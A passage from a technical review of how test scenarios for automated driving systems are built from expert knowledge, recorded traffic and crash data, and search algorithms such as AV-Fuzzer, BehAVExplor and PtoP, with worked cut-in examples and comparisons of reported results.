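Safa and colleagues generated 2,000 variations of each scenario and ran them in CARLA with Autoware driving. They report that the scenarios consistently produced the intended violations, such as running a red light. This is limited evidence about how Autoware drives, because a violation that the script imposes shows only that the reconstruction is faithful. In one scenario, for example, the original driver's brakes had failed, and the simulation forced the vehicle into the intersection to reproduce the crash.

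### Blind spots and published tests

An engineer can trace a failed knowledge-based test to the law, hazard or calculation behind it, which makes the result easy to explain to a developer or a court. The other approaches depend on the same knowledge for their oracles. A recording shows what drivers did, and a search algorithm can find the run with the smallest gap, but neither provides the rule for deciding whether the gap was acceptable.

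The main weakness is that the tests include only what someone thought to describe. Suppose a truck carries cars that face backward, and the perception module mistakes them for oncoming traffic. If an ontology allows vehicles only on lanes, no combination of its concepts can put a car on a truck. Zipfl and colleagues note that some driving systems also use ontologies to make decisions. A system and tests built on the same ontology will lack the same concepts. Simulator maps also limit what can be tested. Li and colleagues count only two roundabouts in CARLA's ten built-in maps.

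Developers can also tune a system to a published test if its values are fixed. In one CARLA Leaderboard test, the car ahead always appears 25 m away, drives at 10 m/s and brakes 20 m before the next intersection. A developer could adjust a system until it handles exactly those values, and its score would rise even if it still failed at 12 m/s. A single fixed test cannot distinguish this from a real improvement, where the system meets the underlying requirement at every speed. To prevent such tuning, an assessor can publish the ranges and keep the exact values secret. The assessor still needs to test several values, because a system that passes the hardest one may fail an easier one.

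## Data-driven testing

Data-driven testing takes its scenarios from recorded traffic or reported crashes. A fleet's recordings can include situations that no expert thought of, such as driving behind a transporter carrying cars that face backward. Recordings can also show how often an event occurs, which a traffic law or a hazard analysis cannot. *Categorizing Data-Driven Methods for Test Scenario Generation to Assess Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reviewed 64 studies and found that most took their data from real driving or police accident records.

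### From a recording to a test

The cut-in illustrates the process. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) uses recordings from one car with three radars and a camera. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times, producing 63 hours of data.

Software combined the radar and camera readings into a list of nearby vehicles. It then gave the vehicles tags such as "changing lane" or "leading vehicle", each with a start and end time. A search for vehicles that became the leading vehicle while changing lanes found 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour.

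Detection errors at this stage affect every later stage. *SAFR-AV* (Pathrudkar, Venkataraman et al., 2023) describes a Siemens platform that automates the process from recording to simulation. Users can search for events such as a merge onto a freeway at over 50 mph. On KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, the platform's turn detector raised no false alarms but found only 60% of the turns. If a detector misses mostly gentle turns, the resulting tests will overrepresent sharp ones.

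The next step reduces each event to a few parameters. For cut-ins, de Gelder and Op den Camp used the gap, the ego vehicle's speed, and the ratio of the other car's speed to the ego vehicle's. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s and the other car at 15 m/s, so this ratio is 0.6.

Simplifying the recorded movement of other vehicles can change the result of a test. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), de Gelder and Op den Camp simulated cut-ins from drone footage of German motorways, first with the other car's recorded movement and then with simplified versions. Treating the lane change as instantaneous generally produced many false failures, because the ego vehicle had less time to react. Including the other car's average acceleration brought the results closer to those from the full recordings.

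Converting recordings to simulator files adds further errors. In *The ConScenD Dataset*, which uses the same drone footage, the simulated speed of braking cars differed from the recorded speed by an average of 4.49 km/h (1.25 m/s). An error of that size in the speed difference between the two cars in the cut-in could raise the smallest safe gap from 13.3 m to 16.2 m.

To create variations, testers fit a probability distribution to the parameters. The 2023 study used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve around each recorded event and averages the curves:

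$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{N h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of recorded cut-ins (297), *d* is the number of parameters (3), *K* is the bell curve and *h* is its width. Drawing a new cut-in means picking a recorded one at random and changing its values slightly. For example, a recorded gap of 12 m might become 12.6 m.

*1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek et al., 2023) calls this kind of sampling exploration because it stays within a logical scenario. The paper distinguishes it from alteration, which changes one concrete scenario until it meets a goal, such as a near miss. The result may fall outside the original ranges.

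The fitted distribution also gives the frequency of extreme cases. De Gelder and Op den Camp used a separate method on only the 10% of cut-ins with the lowest speed ratios. They estimated that the ratio falls below 0.81 once in 10 hours of driving and below 0.42 once in 100 hours. The example's ratio of 0.6 lies between the two. But the 0.42 figure is extrapolated from about 30 cut-ins in only 63 hours of driving.

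### Why gap and speed belong together

Drivers who cut in close ahead of another car usually do so at nearly the same speed as that car. A tester who samples the gap and the speed difference independently loses this relationship.

Suppose half of the cut-ins in a data set have a gap of 10 m and a speed difference of 2 m/s, and the other half have a gap of 50 m and a difference of 10 m/s. Independent sampling produces four combinations:

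| Gap | Speed difference | Time to collision | Share in recordings | Share when sampled independently | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2 m/s | 5 s | 50% | 25% | Pass |
| 50 m | 10 m/s | 5 s | 50% | 25% | Pass |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 1 s | 0% | 25% | Crash |
| 50 m | 2 m/s | 25 s | 0% | 25% | Pass |

A quarter of the sampled cut-ins end in a crash, although no driver in the data set cut in that way. Any failure rate calculated from these samples would be far too high.

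*Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (2016) used 173,692 lane changes by slower cars, recorded by 98 vehicles over three years. The gap in these data was independent of the time to collision. Since the speed difference is the gap divided by the time to collision, it must on average be proportional to the gap. A tester could therefore sample the gap and the time to collision independently, but not the gap and the speed difference.

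Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017), in *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic*, warned that such independence had not been strictly proved and that ignoring a dependence could distort the results. They fitted speed, gap and time to collision jointly with a mixture of nine bell-shaped distributions.

SAFR-AV uses a map and the time-stamped positions and speeds of all vehicles to derive parameters of turns at intersections, such as turning speed and radius. It then learns their joint distributions, which describe how often the values occur together. A speed of 12 m/s and a radius of 10 m may each be common, but together they require a sideways acceleration of 14.4 m/s², more than ordinary tires can provide. Sampling speed and radius separately could often produce such a turn, while a joint distribution gives it almost no probability. For cut-ins, the same method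 would use gap and speed difference. Pathrudkar and colleagues show the distributions and some simulated scenarios, but do not report whether the variations revealed faults in a driving system.

The type of joint model also matters. In *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025) compared three types on about 18 million events in which the car ahead braked, taken from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars. The first was a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. The second was a Gaussian copula, which fits each parameter separately and then links them through a single pattern of correlation. The third combined the two. It consistently beat the Gaussian copula, and it beat the mixture in one of two braking scenarios and roughly matched it in the other.

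Joint models do not always produce more realistic scenarios overall. In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) compared generated scenarios with held-out recorded ones, using a score for which lower is better. When the car ahead braked, their joint model scored 0.84 and the independent version 0.99. For cut-ins, the independent version did slightly better, with 1.28 against 1.30, but they had only 289 cut-ins. The score also reflects all the generated scenarios, most of them harmless, so a few implausible combinations barely change it even though they can cause most of the crashes in a test.

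### When the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path

Log replay is the simplest way to use a recording. The ADS drives the ego vehicle, and all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This works as long as the ego vehicle moves almost exactly as it did in the recording.

Suppose a person drove the recorded car at 25 m/s, and after five seconds another car cut in 15 m ahead. If the ADS drives at 29 m/s in the simulation, after five seconds it is 20 m further along than the human driver was, so it is beside the other car. The replayed car still changes lanes at the recorded time and hits the ego vehicle from the side. A real driver would probably have seen the ego vehicle and waited. If the ADS drives at 21 m/s instead, the car cuts in 35 m ahead and the test becomes too easy.

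The same problem occurs behind the ego vehicle. If the ADS brakes where the human driver did not, the replayed car behind still follows its recorded trajectory and may hit the ego vehicle. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay alone insufficient because the recorded traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions".

One remedy is to replace recorded times with triggers. SAFR-AV can make another car start its turn when the ego vehicle is 50 m from the intersection. In the cut-in, the other car could change lanes when the gap reaches 15 m. Triggers restore the intended test but do not make the car behind brake.

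To make traffic react to the ego vehicle, the simulator needs a model of how drivers respond to each other. A simple model calculates a driver's acceleration from the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars, with a delay for reaction time. More complex models learn driving behavior from recordings. In Waymo's closed-loop simulations, the surrounding traffic reacts when the ego vehicle swerves or brakes.

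Reactive traffic is only as realistic as its driver model. In the 2024 study, de Gelder and Op den Camp ran 3,620 cut-in simulations with each of four models meant to represent a skilled and attentive driver, and the number of collisions ranged from 266 to 538. The models drove the ego vehicle, but the same differences would matter if they drove the surrounding cars. A simulated driver behind the ego vehicle who always brakes early can hide needless hard braking by the ADS, while one who reacts too slowly causes rear-end collisions that a real driver would have avoided.

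### What each source leaves out

Every source contains some kinds of events and misses others:

| Source | Main strength | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous fleet logs | Ordinary driving, with frequencies | Few dangerous events, and only on the fleet's routes |
| Triggered fleet uploads | Large numbers of critical events | Only events that the car's software recognizes |
| Drones and roadside sensors | The paths of all vehicles in view | Few locations, and no data from the ego vehicle's own sensors |
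| Crash reports | Events that caused harm | Near misses are missing, and so are many details |
| Shadow mode | Disagreements between new software and the driver | No evidence of what would have happened next |

The Mercedes-Benz data come from cars that, with the customer's consent, send a report when their assistance systems detect a critical situation. This explains how the company collected so many events, but a hazard that the systems fail to recognize may never trigger a report. The reports also omit ordinary driving, so they cannot by themselves show how often a typical drive becomes critical. Waymo uses an AI model called the Critic to look for undesirable behavior in the millions of miles its cars drive each week. This reduces the need for people to watch recordings, but the Critic can also miss undesirable behavior.

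Drones and roadside sensors record traffic from outside the vehicles. The German drone footage covers six motorway locations and more than 100,000 vehicles. De Gelder and Op den Camp treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and assumed that it could see everything within 100 m, but a real car's sensors might miss a vehicle hidden behind a truck. Drone and roadside data are therefore better suited to testing path planning than perception.

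Crash reports overrepresent factors that make crashes severe. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) compared data sources for turns at intersections and found that motorcycles, mopeds and medium or heavy vehicles made up a much larger share of the fatal crashes than of the other data sets. This bias helps a tester who wants to prevent deaths, but it misrepresents everyday traffic. A crash database also leaves out drivers who faced the same situation and avoided a collision, so it does not show how dangerous the situation usually is.

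In shadow mode, where new software runs in a customer's car without controlling it, the car can save the moments when the software's decision differs from the driver's. Suppose another car cuts in 20 m ahead, driving 10 m/s slower. The software would brake after 0.5 s and the driver brakes after 1 s, both at 6 m/s². Up to 0.5 s, the recording is a fair test of how quickly the software reacts. At 1.5 s, the sensors show a gap of 5.75 m and a speed difference of 7 m/s. With the software in control, they would have shown 8 m and 4 m/s. After 0.5 s, the software is therefore responding to a situation that its own braking would have changed.

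Shadow mode has the same flaw as log replay, even though it runs on a real road. It can find situations worth testing, which developers can then rebuild in a closed-loop simulation. Like differential testing, shadow mode does not show which side was right, and it misses mistakes that both make.

Testers can reduce these biases by combining sources, for example by taking the sequence of events from crash reports and realistic speeds from fleet logs. The 2024 review of 64 studies recommends combining sources as a separate step. It also found that many studies do not define the operational design domain (ODD), so no one can check whether the recordings cover the conditions in which the system will drive.

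### From trajectories to sensor data

The methods described so far mostly produce positions and speeds. These are enough to test a planner, but an end-to-end system also needs sensor data, such as camera images. If a tester moves a recorded car into the ego vehicle's lane, the original video no longer matches the scenario.

Conventional simulators draw images with a game engine. Neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting instead use recorded images to build a 3D model of the street, which can be viewed from nearby positions. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image step by step, guided by a description or a layout of the scene.

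Researchers have begun to combine such image generators with dangerous trajectories. In their 2026 review with practitioners, Song and colleagues describe *Driving in Corner Case*, a 2025 method that uses a prompt to turn a real traffic scene into an adversarial one, with images. They also list SafeMVDrive, another 2025 method, which generates video of safety-critical situations. A tester could use such a tool to add a cut-in to a recording of a quiet street and give the driving system the images its cameras would have captured.

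A world model learns from recordings how a scene changes in response to the ego vehicle's actions. It can generate the next sensor readings as the ADS drives, so the test is closed-loop. Waymo introduced a world model for simulation in February 2026. The company argues that closed-loop simulation reveals rare events before its cars encounter them on the road, but it does not support this argument with measurements of how realistic the simulation is.

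Practitioners see this as a serious gap. In the same 2026 review, they gave a rating of 4.2 out of 5 for importance and urgency to the question of how to validate simulations, including those built with game engines and diffusion models.

Generated images that look real to a person may still be unsuitable for testing, because a neural network can react to details that people do not notice. Testers can check the images better by generating a copy of a recorded drive and comparing how the driving system responds to each version. Suppose the system detects a slower car at 60 m in the real video but only at 45 m in the copy. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, this delays detection by 1.5 s, which could cause a crash in the test that would not happen on the road.

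The tester also needs to run generated drives without the dangerous maneuver, because the collision rate in dangerous scenarios alone cannot separate the effect of the maneuver from that of the images. Suppose the system fails in 20% of generated cut-ins. If it also fails in 18% of generated drives without a cut-in, the images probably cause most of the failures. If it fails in only 1% of those drives, the cut-in is more likely the cause.

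Rare events are also the hardest to generate well. A survey of 91 studies on generative AI for testing by Song and colleagues lists poor performance on underrepresented data and high computing demands among the common limitations. A model trained on thousands of ordinary lane changes but no overturned trucks has little basis for depicting an overturned truck at night.

### Rare events, human crashes and new sensors

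Even large data sets contain few dangerous events. The German drone footage contains 2,992 cut-ins. The other car was at least 5% slower than the ego vehicle and less than two seconds ahead in only 362 of them, and none came close to a collision. De Gelder and Op den Camp had to shorten the distance artificially, to as little as 0.2 s of driving time, to produce failures. The altered cut-ins keep the recorded speeds and movements, but the recordings no longer show how often such cut-ins happen.

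De Gelder and colleagues warn that if the data contain no reckless cut-ins or emergency braking, scenarios generated from a distribution fitted to them are unlikely to contain any either. Kernel density estimation has this limitation because each new scenario is a slightly changed copy of a recorded one. Missing accidents also make the results hard to check. *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving* (2022) modeled traffic at a roundabout from drone footage, but could not compare the simulated risk with reality because the footage showed no accidents.

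Testers can instead make recorded scenes more dangerous. *SaFeR* (2026) changes the path of one recorded vehicle, for example by making a car that drove alongside the ego vehicle cut in sharply. In a comparison, the rival method ADV-BMT caused the most collisions, but most of them were theoretically unavoidable and therefore useless as tests. *SaFeR* limits its changes to keep the scenarios feasible, an approach related to the data-constrained searches in other tools.

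Crashes caused by human drivers are only a partial guide to how automated systems fail. Song, Hu and colleagues argue in *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* that many of these failures differ fundamentally from human errors. They attribute an August 2025 accident, in which a Baidu robotaxi in Chongqing drove through temporary barriers into a construction pit, to a mismatch between the car's map, its perception and the actual road closure, combined with weak management of its operational design domain (ODD). A database of crashes caused by drunk or tired drivers would be unlikely to lead testers to check for such a mismatch.

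Human crashes are still useful if the ADS takes the right role in the simulation, because it shares the road with drivers who make mistakes it would not, such as falling asleep. If a tired driver drifted into another lane and hit a car, the tester can put the ADS in control of the car that was hit to see whether it could have avoided the crash. Such tests depend on what the databases contain, and Song, Hu and colleagues found that accident data sets underrepresent rural hazards and combinations of bad conditions.

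A change of sensors affects some recorded data more than others. If a developer moves the cameras from the windshield to the roof, old videos show the road from the wrong position. If the new car adds lidar, the old recordings have no lidar data. The recorded paths of other vehicles remain valid, so testers of a modular system can send them directly to the prediction and planning modules, skipping perception, which the new sensors affect most. An end-to-end system that takes only raw sensor data cannot use these paths as input, so its developer must record new drives or generate the missing sensor data.

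## Search-based testing

Search-based testing uses an algorithm to construct scenarios that recordings of ordinary traffic rarely contain, such as a dangerous cut-in. The algorithm picks each new scenario based on the results of earlier ones.

### The search loop

Many of these tools use a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection by repeating a short loop:

1. Generate a few scenarios at random, or take them from a stored set.
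2. Run each one in the simulator.
3. Score each run and save any failures.
4. Select the scenarios with the best scores as parents.
5. Create new scenarios by changing a value in a parent (mutation) or combining values from two parents (crossover).
6. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

For the cut-in, suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s, reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². The search varies the gap (5 to 60 m) and the other car's speed (10 to 30 m/s). Each scenario's score is its miss distance, and the two lowest-scoring scenarios in each round become parents.

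| Round | Scenario | Origin | Gap (m) | Other car (m/s) | Miss distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | Random | 45 | 13 | 27.0 |
| | B | Random | 25 | 20 | 20.4 |
| | C | Random | 55 | 17 | 45.7 |
| | D | Random | 35 | 22 | 32.8 |
| Generation 1 | E | Gap from B, speed from A | 25 | 13 | 7.0 |
| | F | Gap from A, speed from B | 45 | 20 | 40.4 |
| | G | B with a shorter gap | 21 | 20 | 16.4 |
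| | H | A with a faster car | 45 | 15 | 31.7 |
| Generation 2 | I | Gap from G, speed from E | 21 | 13 | 3.0 |
| | J | E with a shorter gap | 17 | 13 | Collision |
| | K | E with a slower car | 25 | 11 | 1.7 |
| | L | G with a slower car | 21 | 16 | 9.8 |

Crossover produced the largest improvement by combining the slow car from scenario A with the short gap from B to create E. In J, the ego vehicle hits the other car with a speed difference of 3.5 m/s. At this combination of speeds, Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid a collision at any gap above 16.2 m, so the crash at a 17 m gap also breaks the regulation.

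Random sampling would have done equally well here. About 8% of the combinations in these ranges end in a collision, so a tester who drew them at random would need about 12 runs on average to find one, the same number as in the table. Search is more useful when failures are rarer and scenarios have more parameters. For example, one CARLA map has 372 starting points for vehicles, which gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to place the ego vehicle and five others.

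### From more failures to different failures

*AV-FUZZER* (Li et al., 2020) applied the search loop to Apollo. A scenario is a list of maneuvers for each surrounding car, such as accelerating to a certain speed and then changing lanes. Mutation replaces one maneuver, and crossover swaps cars between two scenarios. Throughout a run, the tool takes the distance the ego vehicle could travel without hitting anything and subtracts the distance it needs to stop. The scenario's score is the lowest value of this difference.

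AV-Fuzzer also changes the basic loop in two ways. When it finds a near miss, it pauses the main search and tries close variants of that scenario. When the score stops improving, it generates 1,000 random candidates and restarts from those least similar to anything it has tried. It compares the candidates by their planned paths, so this step needs no simulation.

Li and colleagues gave each method ten hours on a freeway and ten on an urban road. A simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so ten hours allowed about 170 runs. AV-Fuzzer found 13 safety violations, a reinforcement learning method found five, and random testing found one. In one violation, a car overtook the ego vehicle and cut in. Apollo had detected the car behind it but did not predict the cut-in, and braked too late. A Pony.ai test vehicle had a similar crash in California.

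AV-Fuzzer found five types of violation in its first 20 hours. After another 180 hours, it had found 59 violations but no new types. The researchers interpreted this as saturation. A search can stop finding new types because the system has no other faults, or because the search keeps returning to the same kind of near miss.

*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) addressed the second possibility by rewarding new behavior. The tool divides each drive into overlapping one-second windows and sorts these into ten groups by the ego vehicle's movement, so that a drive becomes a string of letters such as AABBC. To compare two drives, the tool counts the positions where the letters differ, adds the difference in length, and divides by the length of the longer string. AABBC and AABCCC differ in one position and in length by one, so their distance is 2/6 = 0.33. The tool keeps a scenario as a possible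 parent if its distance from all earlier drives exceeds 0.4, or if it came closer to a violation than its own parent did.

BehAVExplor was compared with AV-Fuzzer and random testing on Apollo 6.0 in four situations. Each method ran five times for 12 hours. Collisions, illegal lane-line crossings and failures to reach the destination counted as violations, which were sorted by hand into distinct kinds. BehAVExplor found 16 kinds, AV-Fuzzer 12 and random testing 10. Random testing did much better than in the 2020 experiment, partly because it now started from stored scenarios and had more ways to succeed.

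The same study shows that counting violations alone can favor a less useful method. In the left-turn scenario, BehAVExplor found 78.0 violations of 8.0 kinds on average. Without the reward for new behavior, it found more violations (87.8) but only 4.6 kinds, so developers would have to read more reports to learn about fewer problems.

In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the goal of the search. They first looked for conflicts, in which two vehicles pass through the same place within three seconds of each other. Reaching a point two seconds after another car merged there counts as a conflict, even though two seconds is an ordinary following gap. Conflicts are much more common than near misses, so they give the search more varied starting points.

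In the first stage, the score is the number of conflicts in a scenario. The tool looks for vehicles that pass through the same place up to 15 seconds apart and changes the other vehicle's speed by 1 m/s over its whole approach, so that the two arrive closer together. The scenario with the most conflicts goes on to the second stage, where the score is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3 - \Delta t_i) + (3 - \Delta t_{min})$$

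Here *N* is the number of conflicts, Δ*t* is the time between the two vehicles in each conflict, and Δ*t*<sub>min</sub> is the shortest of these times. Two conflicts with times of 1 s and 2 s score 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. Changes at this stage are shorter and sharper. For example, a car ahead may slow by 2 to 6 m/s in the last second before the conflict.

The main experiment used Apollo 7.0 on a straight road with two other vehicles. Each method had 1,600 search steps and three repetitions. MOSAT, the third method, is a genetic search that combines small maneuvers into larger patterns.

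| Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Steps to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-based | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |

AV-Fuzzer caused almost as many collisions as the conflict-based method but found fewer than half as many types, so its earlier saturation was probably due to its search as well as the system being tested. The conflict-based method's advantage over MOSAT is less certain, because the number of types it found varied between runs (9, 12 and 11). Its first stage clearly helped, since the method found seven types without that stage and only four when random changes also replaced the targeted ones.

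### Several scores and faster models

Combining several measures into a single score can hide progress toward a particular failure. For example, a search might minimize the sum of the distances to the nearest car and to a solid lane line. A run that comes within 1 m of a car and 3 m of the line scores 4, while a run that comes within 1.9 m of both scores 3.8. The search would rank the second run as better, although the first came closer to a crash.

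Many-objective search keeps the scores separate. It discards a scenario only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. If each of two scenarios is better on a different score, neither eliminates the other. This helps when a system has several requirements that fail in different situations. With many scores, however, this rule discards few scenarios, so selection does less to guide the search.

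When simulation is slow, the search can use a surrogate model, a quick approximation trained on earlier runs, to predict the scores of new scenarios. It can try thousands of candidates on the surrogate and simulate only the most promising. If a simulation takes ten minutes and a prediction takes a hundredth of a second, even an imprecise surrogate can save days.

The time a surrogate saves depends on how long it takes to train. Cheng and colleagues' comparison included SAMOTA, which combines many-objective search with surrogates. SAMOTA spent 5.74 of its 12 hours on training, prediction and other analysis, compared with 0.70 hours for random testing. It therefore had 55% as much simulation time, and found eight kinds of violation, fewer than random testing. The result may not hold for surrogates in general, because the researchers had to adapt SAMOTA from a different driving system and simulator.

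### Steering traffic during the run

The searches described so far fix the other vehicles' maneuvers before each run. If the ego vehicle slows down early, a planned cut-in may happen too far ahead to be dangerous. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. A simulated driver trained this way can learn to wait until the ego vehicle is close before changing lanes.

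*From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests such a program. At each step, the program receives another road user's position and heading relative to the ego vehicle. It can make cars and bicycles brake, accelerate, keep their lane or change lanes, and can move pedestrians in four directions. The reward rises as the road user gets closer to the ego vehicle. The program trained for 1,000 runs on each map before testing began, which is worthwhile only if the tester expects to run many tests afterward.

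An alternative to reinforcement learning, based on an earlier method called KING, calculates small changes in steering and speed from gradients. The two methods were about equally effective against Apollo. Reinforcement learning caused slightly more violations on the highway and city maps. The gradient method did better on the compact urban and rural maps, where most roads have a single lane and a program that relies on lane changes has fewer options.

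Steering works better if the road users start in suitable places. Liang and colleagues' tool, PtoP, chooses these with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which moves a group of points, or particles, at the same time. Each particle is the starting position and heading of one road user. A small neural network, trained during the tests, predicts how dangerous each start is. The particles then move according to

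$$\text{shift}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\left(c_{ij}\,g_j + \beta\,r_{ij}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of particles. For each particle *j*, *g* points in the direction in which the predicted danger rises fastest, *c* is larger the closer *j* is to particle *i*, and *r* points away from *j*. The first term pulls the particles toward danger. The second pushes them apart, with a strength set by β, so that they do not all end up in the same place. Before this step, PtoP picks the random arrangement that is least like those it has already run.

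Liang and colleagues ran 400 tests per map in CARLA, each with 20 other road users, and repeated them four times. A violation was a collision, crossing a solid line, running a red light, or standing still for more than 15 seconds when a route was available. The table shows the percentage of tests in which Apollo 8.0 committed a violation. GARL combines genetic search with reinforcement learning.

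| Map | PtoP | MOSAT | GARL | KING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact urban | 23.1 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| Highway | 18.3 | 15.7 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Rural | 30.1 | 24.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| City | 19.8 | 17.4 | 17.9 | 17.1 |

The paper's largest reported improvement, 27.68%, is a relative increase in violation rate, from 18.06% to 23.06% of tests. Against the best rival on each map, the gain was 2 to 4 percentage points, and in four of the twelve comparisons the difference in violation rate was not statistically significant. The evidence for greater variety is stronger, because PtoP's failures started from more varied positions than every rival's on every map, and these differences were all significant.

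### Comparing methods, and the access they need

It is hard to tell from these experiments which method is best, because the studies use different versions of Apollo, different simulators and different definitions of a failure. Researchers also often have to reimplement the tools they compare against. AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor were both written for the LGSVL simulator, which its maker discontinued in 2022.

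*Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) presents a common platform, built on CARLA, that connects 12 driving systems and five test methods through a single interface. All the methods describe scenarios in the same basic terms, such as the points a vehicle drives through, the weather and the timing of the traffic lights. The platform can run several simulations at once, and test throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of simulators.

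Drivora can also put the same driving system in control of several vehicles. In one test, three vehicles blocked each other, a fault that cannot appear when only one vehicle runs the system. In another, a system based on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, mistook a speed limit sign for a stop sign and stood still. These tests are demonstrations, and Cheng, Briand and Zhou plan to follow them with a systematic comparison of methods, for which the platform is suited.

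Most searches treat the driving system as a black box because positions and speeds are enough to calculate the score. Module-directed searches, however, use internal messages. Drivora records both the traffic and each system's internal logs, so a tester could build a score from either.

A search with a black-box score may also need access to the system's internals to avoid false failures. In the BehAVExplor experiments, slow lidar simulation would have delayed Apollo's perception module and caused such failures. The experiments therefore bypassed perception and sent Apollo the true positions of the other vehicles. This required a connection behind the perception module and prevented the search from finding perception faults.

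### Crashes that no system could avoid

The main objection to search-based testing is that many of the crashes it finds are useless, either because they are duplicates or because no driver could have avoided them. The reanalysis described earlier attributed most of the crashes AV-Fuzzer found to other vehicles.

The choice of score can make this worse. Suppose the tester in the cut-in example replaced miss distance with speed at impact. The search would move toward the shortest gap (5 m) and the slowest car (10 m/s). The ego vehicle would then hit the other car after 0.33 s, before it could react.

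For cut-ins, testers can use Regulation 157 as a simple filter, keeping only crashes at gaps where it requires the system to avoid a collision. Most situations have no such formula, so tools use rougher rules. Chen and colleagues record only collisions that the ego vehicle caused. Their second stage leaves alone any car behind the ego vehicle in the same lane, because a rear-end collision would probably be that car's fault. PtoP counts any collision with another vehicle as a violation. In one of its published cases, a cyclist suddenly moves into the ego vehicle's lane and the vehicle hits the cyclist despite braking sharply.

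No rule of this kind can settle how much bad driving by others a system should handle. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* suggests that the operational design domain (ODD) should include the misbehavior a system is expected to tolerate. A crash caused by listed misbehavior would then count as a weakness of the system, while one caused by unlisted misbehavior would fall outside its ODD. The review acknowledges that nobody can define an ODD completely, so the boundary remains vague.

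### Adding realism to the score

A crash can be avoidable and still be so unusual that it matters little. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, included realism in the score. Their framework, OSG, trains a model on recorded traffic to estimate how likely each combination of parameters is. For a cut-in, a combination that often occurs in the recordings gets a high score for naturalness. OSG also scores danger, based on collisions and the shortest time to collision, and combines the two:

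$$G = \left(ADV^{\,\omega^2} + NAT^{\,(1-\omega)^2}\right)^{e^{\omega(1-\omega)}}$$

*ADV* is danger and *NAT* is naturalness, both scaled from 0 to 1. The tester sets ω between 0 and 1. At ω = 1, the exponent of *NAT* is zero, so only danger affects the ranking, and at ω = 0, only naturalness does. The outer exponent changes the scores but not the order of scenarios for a given ω.

To avoid duplicates, OSG groups scenarios with similar parameters into "species" and searches for the best one in each group. This keeps the whole search from converging on one dangerous scenario, such as a cut-in at a short gap.

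The experiments covered five driving systems and six common types of pre-crash situation. For each pair, Yan and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios per setting and repeated this ten times. The average share that ended in an accident was:

| Setting | Accidents |
|---|---|
| ω = 0 (most natural) | 7.0% |
| ω = 0.3 | 24.0% |
| ω = 0.5 | 29.3% |
| ω = 0.7 | 34.1% |
| ω = 1 (most dangerous) | 41.7% |
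| BehAVExplor | 14.1% |

The setting works as intended, but it makes OSG hard to compare with BehAVExplor, because OSG causes half as many accidents or three times as many depending on ω. Even at ω = 1, BehAVExplor caused more accidents for Apollo in the simplest cut-in (23.1% against 15.1%). The 7% figure is also not an accident rate for real traffic, because the algorithm still chose the scenarios. Estimating real rates requires different sampling methods.

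Medium settings reveal faults that extreme settings miss. In one scenario, a car slowly crosses a short way over the lane line and stops. InterFuser misjudges how far the car has crossed and hits it. A search for maximum danger produces sudden swerves instead.

The mix of scenarios can also change which system looks safer, so a published ranking means little unless the reader knows the mix. On only the most natural scenarios, a simple rule-based driver scored 86.2 out of 100 and Apollo scored 84.4. When the score covered all risk levels, with most weight on the medium ones, Apollo scored 85.1 and the rule-based driver 61.7.

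People can judge realism too. Liang and colleagues showed 30 experienced drivers 12 videos of PtoP's failures and asked how realistic the other vehicles' movements were. The median rating was above neutral for every video, and the average was below neutral for only one. One driver objected to a scene in which two cars changed lanes at the same moment and collided. Such ratings can identify absurd scenes, but they do not measure how often a plausible scene occurs.

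### Synthetic crashes compared with real ones

*Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compares simulated crashes with real crashes of autonomous vehicles. The synthetic set, DeepScenario, contains 1,049 usable collisions. Its creators produced them by running Apollo on a simulated map of San Francisco, with random, greedy and reinforcement-learning searches. The real set contains 282 collisions of vehicles in autonomous mode, which companies reported to the California authorities.

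| Feature | Real collisions | Synthetic collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5% | 49% |
| Darkness | 33% | 50% |
| Unusual road conditions, such as roadworks | 3% | 0% |
| Rear-end collision | 63% | 41% |
| Sideswipe | 17% | 35% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10% |

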